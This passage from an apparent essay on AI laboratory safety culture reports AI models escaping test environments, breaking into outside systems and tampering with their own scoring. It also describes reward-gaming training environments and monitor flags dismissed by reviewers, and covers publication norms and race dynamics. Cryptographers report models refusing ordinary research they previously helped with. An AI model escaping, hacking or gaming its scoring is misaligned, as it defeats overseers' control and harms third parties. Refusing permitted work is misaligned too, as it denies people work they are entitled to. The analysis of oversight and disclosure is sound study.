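The other failure was worse. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which, months before the break-in, two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Better records would not have helped, because the warning had reached people who could act on it. The executives' reasoning resembles that of the managers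 who approved the Challenger launch.

Anthropic's admissions concern more routine decisions. By the spring, the company was making training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Conscientious people could do this without meaning to take a risk. Suppose that a company has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are flawed, and that its monitor flags 90 of the flawed ones and 90 sound ones. Half of all flags are then false alarms, and a reviewer with a long queue may come to expect them. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the valid flags, 18 flawed environments stay in use, in addition to the 10 that the monitor missed. The reviewers' mistakes nearly triple the number of flawed environments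 in training, from 10 to 28.

Anthropic has some evidence that such flaws matter. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. But the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few would do in an ordinary training run. Anthropic says only that its remaining flaws may have contributed to the July incidents.

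Some OpenAI staff may also have become used to problems of this kind. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to the company that quotes an employee's remark to Time magazine. The employee said the incident felt from outside like "a big warning shot", but then referred to related incidents within the company. If colleagues had stopped finding such incidents alarming, that would be normalisation of deviance, but one remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence.

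OpenAI's reorganisation of its safety work is also hard to interpret. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the researchers leading this work all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Spreading safety work across a company can make it part of everyone's routine, but it can also leave nobody with enough authority to stop a release.

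### Evidence of a healthier culture

Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet, since neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. But it told them within four days of starting its review, published an account three days later and encouraged other laboratories to search their own records. It also learned from a competitor's accident, which Chernobyl's operators never had the chance to do.

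OpenAI had less choice about disclosure, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack and was investigating it. Even so, one day after discovering the connection, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and let METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. In September it released six more reports of worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. As with Edmondson's hospital wards, more reports may be a sign of closer attention.

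Anthropic also publicly revised its account of its incidents. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it thought they also reflected two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The revision is a good sign because it was less flattering to Anthropic's models, but the company was still judging itself. It planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

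Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", meaning that investigators look for causes instead of culprits so that people are not afraid to say what they did. This approach works best when the investigation explains why people's decisions seemed reasonable at the time. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This omission matters for judging safety culture because outsiders still can't tell why the team that noticed the problem in May did not raise a wider alarm. Diane Vaughan, by contrast, could explain the Challenger launch because she had records of how engineers and managers argued about the seals.

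### Culture or reaction?

Almost any company will be careful for a while after a public embarrassment. Safety culture should also produce caution when nothing has gone visibly wrong, so it helps to ask what prompted each decision.

| What the company did | When (2026) | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training | February | Signs that the model was learning to game its rewards |
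| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | April | Flaws appearing faster than staff could fix them |
| Anthropic moved about 150 engineers | From April | Concern that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
| Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests | 23 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | By mid-August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
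| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Around August | Its own incidents |

Anthropic's decisions in the spring are the best evidence of safety culture in the table, because they were expensive and no outsider was demanding them. Anthropic was still reacting in a sense, since by then its checking system was under strain and some training runs had accidentally used the models' written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. But reacting to small internal problems before they cause harm is a large part of a good safety culture.

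Anthropic acknowledges that its security work had overlooked tests, especially those run by other companies. In April, while it was strengthening its defences, its models were breaking into real companies from a partner's test environment, and nobody noticed for about three months. A laboratory that is cautious about the dangers it has in mind can evidently still be careless about one it considers routine.

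OpenAI's pause is harder to classify. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its commitment to pause at the Critical level predated the incident. This would make the pause similar to an error budget, a limit agreed in advance. But the break-in and the Astra results came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the commitment alone would have led to the pause. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause in February and then paused some training anyway, which suggests a written commitment isn't always necessary.

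Companies also have other reasons to pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom credits OpenAI with a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but argues that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who both led safety-related teams. A pause to retain worried staff would still be cautious, and it would show that employees' beliefs can affect a company's decisions even when executives do not share them.

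The laboratories' public statements were a poor guide to what they were doing. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By then Anthropic had probably paused its riskier training environments, since it later listed that pause among the changes of the previous month. This was consistent with its statement, because a company can pause some training environments without pausing a whole model. But someone comparing the two companies' announcements in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down.

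Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses "a good first step". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Adler wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across frontier AI companies instead of ad hoc decisions. His objection also applies within a single company. If executives decide each time whether an incident is bad enough to stop work, employees cannot rely on them to stop the next time. A reaction becomes part of the culture only if it changes what staff do after the publicity fades, and the pauses were too short to show this.

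### From pauses to rules

OpenAI did change some of its rules. Under the monitoring system it described in August, serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers could not meet. It also directly addresses the habit of dismissing alarms, though it causes some unnecessary stops and uses considerable computing power.

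*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months. Another escape counts against OpenAI's new safeguards, but the second pause also suggests that stopping work was becoming a normal response.

On 28 September the company went further and published guidelines on safety cases for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used them. Whoever writes a safety case must explain why the steps staff have taken make the system safe enough, and give evidence for each claim, rather than just confirm on a checklist that the steps were completed.

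OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Earlier safety frameworks concentrated on release, but the summer's incidents happened during testing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted, which makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as engineers are about aircraft.

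*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process should work. The training team writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Those in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

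The individual veto may be the most important of these rules. Suppose three leaders review a case with a serious flaw, and each independently has a 50% chance of spotting it. The company would stop the run 50% of the time if a majority had to object, and 87.5% of the time if one objection were enough. The real improvement would be smaller, because reviewers who read the same documents and work for the same employer are likely to miss the same things. They also have to be willing to use the veto when a release is due.

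The dissenting report addresses a different weakness, which is that a team that wants its training run to continue will naturally look for reasons to think it safe. Kroll and colleagues doubted that appointed critics achieve much, but under OpenAI's rules the critic's objections go to people who can act on them. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them, and it has not said how often a leader has stopped a run.

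### A model held back

OpenAI had already delayed a model before it wrote these guidelines. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing Astra's release because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI was acting on its own test results. In the case of the two employees' emails, the schedule had taken priority. But news of the delay came only 17 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, when another accident would have been especially damaging. The planned release date was also unclear, so outsiders could not tell how much time the company was giving up. It would be a harder test if a model stayed too dangerous to release while competitors released theirs.

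### Outsiders in the building

Outside review can make up for some weaknesses of an internal culture, because outsiders have less reason to protect a release date and have not grown used to the company's problems. In their review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents.

In November OpenAI extended this approach. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations whose staff would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control or the alignment of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week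 visit to check how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

The assessors' independence depends heavily on these terms. OpenAI agreed to their access and can presumably decline to renew it, so the assessors have some reason to avoid offending the company. Its rules require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods. Apollo Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without such an explanation, readers could mistake a favourable report based on narrow access for a finding that there were no problems.

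Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Altman said that OpenAI would do so too, but the pilot limits access to agreed topics. Limited access is enough to check a particular claim, but it makes assessors less likely to find a problem that a company does not suspect, such as the one in Anthropic's outsourced tests.

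### Doubts among the staff

By late November, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources said that these models were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first or no longer grasped how serious the risks were.

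Two dozen sources cannot show what thousands of employees think, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The report is still informative about safety culture because the sources described a disagreement between staff and executives, and employees who trusted their managers to act on bad news would have less reason to take it to the press. However, the companies had not released the models in question, so the people who wanted restraint were at least partly getting it.

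An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the events of the summer support this. All the break-ins happened during tests, several involved models that the public could not use, and the companies had switched off safeguards that they apply to released products. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it but does little about a model that escapes from a test. It also leaves fewer outsiders who could notice when something goes wrong.

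## Norms about what to study and what to publish

Employees who debate whether to keep a model internal face a version of an old question about when researchers should withhold what they have made or learned. Scientists have usually answered "hardly ever". In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton listed the open sharing of findings among the norms of science, alongside organised scepticism, the habit of testing one another's claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes how AI researchers put these ideals into practice through shared public tests, peer review and the release of code and data. Openness lets others find mistakes and build on good work, which also speeds up the field.

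### The case for keeping a result secret

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are one example. Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2011 paper.

Withholding a potentially harmful result makes the most sense if publication would help attackers more than defenders, if attackers would not soon get the result anyway, and if everyone who knows it can keep it secret. Two researchers could agree on all of this and still decide differently because of their attitudes to risk, since withholding gives up fairly certain benefits to avoid an uncertain harm.

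### Who gains more from publication?

AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from software security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why this often works. Programmers can usually fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so they learn little from its publication.

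Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. In the 1960s, publishing methods of enriching uranium would have helped countries build nuclear bombs but not protect themselves against them.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to these cases than to software, because many misuses of AI exploit people's habits. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and no software update can change that. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction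 of cases. They leave out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, which may outweigh the harm.

A simplified example shows how much the speed of the fix matters. Suppose attackers would discover a method on their own after 24 months, and defenders start work as soon as they hear of it.

| Time for a fix to reach everyone | Attackers' opportunity if researchers publish now | Attackers' opportunity if researchers tell only defenders |
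|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | None |
| 36 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| No fix exists | Permanent, starting now | Permanent, starting in 24 months |

Telling only the defenders is better in every row, provided they keep the secret. The advantage is small for an ordinary software flaw and large when the fix is slow. If there is no fix, secrecy only delays the harm. Publication can still be better if it attracts many more people to work on the problem. If they cut the time to a fix from 36 months to 10, attackers would have 10 months to use the method, instead of 12 under secrecy.

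### Would attackers get it anyway?

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. A powerful state may not need the paper, and an amateur may not understand it. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A new idea mainly helps strong research groups, while working code helps less skilled ones. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, help people who could not afford to train it.

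Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The excuse is much weaker for a whole field than for one person, as is Carla's argument that a rival would build the same system anyway. But a norm restrains only those who accept it, so the excuse is more convincing when the other team belongs to a hostile intelligence service.

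Secrets are also hard to keep when many people know them. If ten teams know a result and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. The team most willing to take the risk can therefore decide for all of them. Leaks are another problem. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before it released the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days. The company had meant to release them eventually, so it may have guarded them less carefully than a laboratory would guard something it meant to keep secret.

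### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use the model's plausible text to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, ending with the largest. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

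Critics doubted that the gradual release of GPT-2 would achieve anything. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

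OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported what it had learned. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, so the final release added little credibility. Extremism researchers showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but did not think this was accurate enough to rely on alone. If 1% of a website's articles were machine-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written.

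OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, though it could not monitor every use. The students' copy was public for part of this period, so the finding supports the view that GPT-2 was not very dangerous more than the view that withholding it prevented harm. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended withholding the model as a way to set a precedent for handling riskier research later, and as practice the exercise had fairly few drawbacks.

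### Asking authors about harm

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tried a milder approach. They left authors free to publish but required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, both good and bad. They gave little guidance, and authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examines 300 of these statements. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs and the environment, and also about efficiency and robustness, which are at least partly technical merits of a method. The statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Some authors recommended ways to reduce the harms they described. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements and compares how authors' engagement varied with their subject,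 location and type of employer.

In 2021, after one year, the organisers replaced the requirement with a question in a longer checklist to give authors more guidance and flexibility, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). The question in the 2024 version, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), is whether the paper discusses potential positive and negative impacts on society.

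Evidence from another conference suggests that such questions do not make authors think very hard. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines the checklists of 3,124 papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Authors did better on questions about reproducing their results than on those about ethics and social impact, and most dismissed the risks of their work. They apparently knew their answers would be public. Some were surely right that their papers posed no real danger, but a checklist makes it hard to tell them apart from authors who had not considered the question.

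Part of the problem is that authors fill in the form after they have finished the research, when they want the conference to accept it and have little to gain by describing a serious danger. Researchers at Stanford University introduced a review that requires applicants to consider harm to society before they can receive funding, when a project's design is much easier to change.

### A model for defenders only

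In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model than GPT-2, from general release. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model, gives this as the main reason for the decision. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Before staff could use an early version widely, Anthropic had also spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, which it had not done for any previous model.

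Telling defenders first should work well here, because software makers can fix flaws quickly once they know about them. Anthropic also published a long account of what the model could do and how it had misbehaved in tests, so outsiders could learn about the danger without access to the model.

Anthropic states that its safety framework did not require the decision. This suggests real caution by the company's leaders, but also means the framework would not oblige them to make the same choice again. The defenders' head start was also temporary. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September, less than five months later, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

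### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic has published some discoveries that sound dangerous, including two attacks on cryptography that its researchers found with Mythos Preview and released in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack against HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals could not exploit them.

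Publication also let other cryptographers check the results. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack on HAWK was easy to check because anyone could run it against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the keys. Experts had to examine the AES result more closely because it was a subtler improvement in speed.

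On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

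*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. The US administration asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the laboratories paused.

The case for withholding is much stronger here than it was for GPT-2. The fix is slow because organisations everywhere have to replace their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most defenders also need to know only that they should switch, while an attacker needs the details of the method.

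The discovery is less likely to stay rare. Two companies made such findings separately within months, and VandeHei reports that Google had made some progress too. This suggests other capable groups could soon follow, as the two companies acknowledge by noting that American laboratories are not the only ones. The warning may also encourage others to look, a problem physicists faced when they tried to keep fission research quiet in 1939 and 1940. Secrecy may therefore gain only months, but those months are valuable if people use them to replace weak systems.

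### What secrecy costs

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure of flaws in systems that people rely on, but objects to slowing the research that finds them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed. If fewer people are allowed to try, weaknesses will last longer, and hostile states may find them first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the point is widely accepted in the field.

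Anthropic and OpenAI quoted Goldwasser's argument with approval in the statement announcing safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Three days later, Grubbs (2026) wrote in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that some of his fellow academic cryptographers said frontier models were refusing to help with ordinary research that they would have assisted with a few weeks before. Anthropic's new rules applied even to customers in its verification programme for security work. The company admitted that the rules might block harmless work but expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Because cryptographers are a tiny fraction of users, that could still be a large share of the sessions that matter to them.

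Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and small firms won't get. Some academics might then leave to do secret work at AI laboratories, and some of the best young cryptographers from other countries might choose not to study in the United States. He also points out that engineers need these models to find vulnerable systems and design replacements, so broad restrictions could delay the repairs that secrecy is supposed to allow time for. He was writing before the scope of the rules was clear, but he raises a problem that a calculation about attackers and defenders can miss, which is that whoever decides what stays secret gains power over everyone else's research.

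Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether those decisions are wise. VandeHei reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". This may be prudent, but the NSA also breaks codes, so it has reasons other than public safety to want few people to know about such weaknesses.

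However, publishing a safety claim does not guarantee that anyone will test it. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten published papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

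### Open weights

In summer 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about publishing model weights, a more drastic kind of openness. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* links the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed about as well as the leading models, and to the July break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

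Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that making AI widely available helps prevent a few companies and governments from controlling it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop open models, but he did not call for a complete ban on open weights. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the US government, to test models before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported investment in open AI, although his company sells closed models.

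These positions suit the companies' businesses, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. That is a reason to examine the arguments closely, but it does not refute either side.

The best argument for caution is that releasing weights is irreversible. A company that discovers a danger in a hosted model can restrict it or switch it off, but it cannot recall copies people have downloaded. Sunstein's case for keeping options open therefore applies quite directly. But users of a closed model depend on its owner's continuing permission, and the cryptographers who lost access in December show that this is a real disadvantage. Defenders who hold the weights can also study a model in ways its owner might not allow.

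The case for releasing a model's weights depends largely on what the model can do. It is fairly strong if defenders can use the model's abilities as quickly as attackers can, as they often can with software flaws. It is much weaker if the model can help with biological weapons, because there may be no quick defence against them. Keeping a model closed also protects people less once an equally capable open model exists.

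### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety researchers think they should avoid work that also makes AI more capable, or at least not publish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation in California, announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly for this reason. These researchers usually worry about careless developers rather than criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can apply their framework to this case too, by considering whether a result would help careless developers more than it helps people make AI safe.

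Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why people disagree about the norm against publishing research that makes models more capable. It improved models' behaviour but also made them more useful, so a strict version of the norm would have counted against publishing it. But if its inventors had kept it secret, other companies might have released models that were harder to control.

Supporters of the norm reply that a small gain in safety is not worth it if the work also greatly speeds up AI progress, since safety researchers need time to solve the harder problems. Opponents answer that useful safety work often improves models too, so a strict norm would forbid much of the best research. Researchers have tried to measure this overlap. A secret safety method also protects only the models of those who know it. The people most likely to follow the norm are those who worry most about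 AI, so more of this work would be left to people who worry less.

A reasonable compromise is to judge each result by its likely effects instead of its label. A test that reveals deception in models, for example, probably helps safety much more than capability. A cheaper way to train models is mainly a capability advance, even if a safety team discovers it.

### A code for secrets

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms its beliefs in a 2024 ethnography, a study based on close observation of a group. In Navaie's summary, they describe a close-knit community with roots in effective altruism, which exchanges ideas through online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Its members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and they risk becoming an intellectual monoculture. In such a community, a researcher with a dangerous result may just ask a few trusted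 friends whether to publish it, and those friends are likely to share the same assumptions.

Navaie's proposed code of research norms would replace this with a formal procedure. The code has eight principles, including reporting failures as well as successes and having an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. Researchers could publish everything, remove dangerous details, share them only with approved outsiders, or delay release. Drug companies offer a partial model, since they publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug.

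To withhold a result, researchers would need the approval of a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would record who might misuse the result, how much harm they could do, whether partial release would be enough, what form of release it chose and when it would review the decision. The public would see that a restriction existed, who had approved it and when the review was due. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then decide.

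The December statement on cryptography would meet only some of these requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were withholding something and gave their general reasons, but they named no decision-makers and set no date for reconsidering. They may have had good reasons to be vague about the discovery itself, but a review date seems unlikely to have helped an attacker.

The code is largely untested. When two raters applied it to three papers, they gave the same score in 83% of cases. This suggests that people can use the code, but not that it improves research. It could also become another form that authors fill in without much thought, as seems to have happened with the EMNLP checklist. To counter this, Navaie proposes choosing claims by lottery for independent checking, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check.

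The larger obstacle is cost, because a laboratory that followed the code alone would pay for reviews and hostile replications while its competitors spent that money on faster progress. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require compliance before accepting papers that make important safety claims, regulators to adopt similar requirements, and funders to set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to disprove those claims.

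## Why one laboratory's caution may not slow the field

A laboratory that spends more on safety than its competitors may fall behind them without making the world safer. Carla built her system because she expected a rival to build the same thing just as soon and with no more care. Whether her reasoning is sound depends on how close the rivals are, how much danger they see and how they would respond if someone else held back.

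### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

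Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At enmity 0 a team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how skilled the other is. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in skill L and the enmity e. The rival has two options:

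- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e) to the rival.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − L. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − L, so this option is worth about s − L.

The rival gains by overtaking if s − L is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to L/e without giving the rival a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and L/e.

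With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8, it would lose, because the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5. That victory would be worth almost 0.5 to the rival, compared with 0.4 if the leader won. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, measuring the lead over the second-place team.

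They also compare what happens when teams know more or less about one another. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams cannot tell how close their rivals are, because cutting a few precautions then gains a team little on average, whereas it gains much more if the team knows a rival is close. Frontier laboratories know a good deal about their rivals because they can test one another's released models.

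Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own skill. Weak teams then take the most risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be a weak one. At an enmity of 0.5 and skills between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. More information can also reduce the danger when enmity is low and skill matters little.

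### What the racing model leaves out

In the model, everyone agrees on how dangerous a given safety level is, but real researchers disagree, and a rival's optimism can do as much harm as its hostility. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 but the rival believes disasters are only half as likely as they really are. The rival would then overtake the leader whenever it could. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety from 0.6 to 0.3, so that even a rival taking no precautions could only draw level. This raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, although the leader's own beliefs have not changed. The least worried serious competitor can therefore affect the outcome more than the average researcher in a survey.

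The model also assumes that the race has an end and a large prize for finishing first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, doubt that this is always true. They point out that a company arriving later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. AI development may also be a permanent contest to stay ahead. A company in such a contest still has a reason to hurry, but losing one round matters less, and it can respond in the next round to what its rivals did.

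Precautions don't always slow a company down, either. Customers may pay more for a reliable product, and some safety methods also make AI models more useful. The model fits best where safety work brings the company little benefit, as when it prevents a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing such harms.

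Competition does not ruin safety in every industry. Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

### When cooperation pays

Whether laboratories can avoid a race depends on what each expects to gain from breaking a safety agreement. Suppose two laboratories have promised to maintain a certain level of safety. Each number is the value of an outcome to the laboratory making the choice.

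| | The other laboratory is careful | The other laboratory cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
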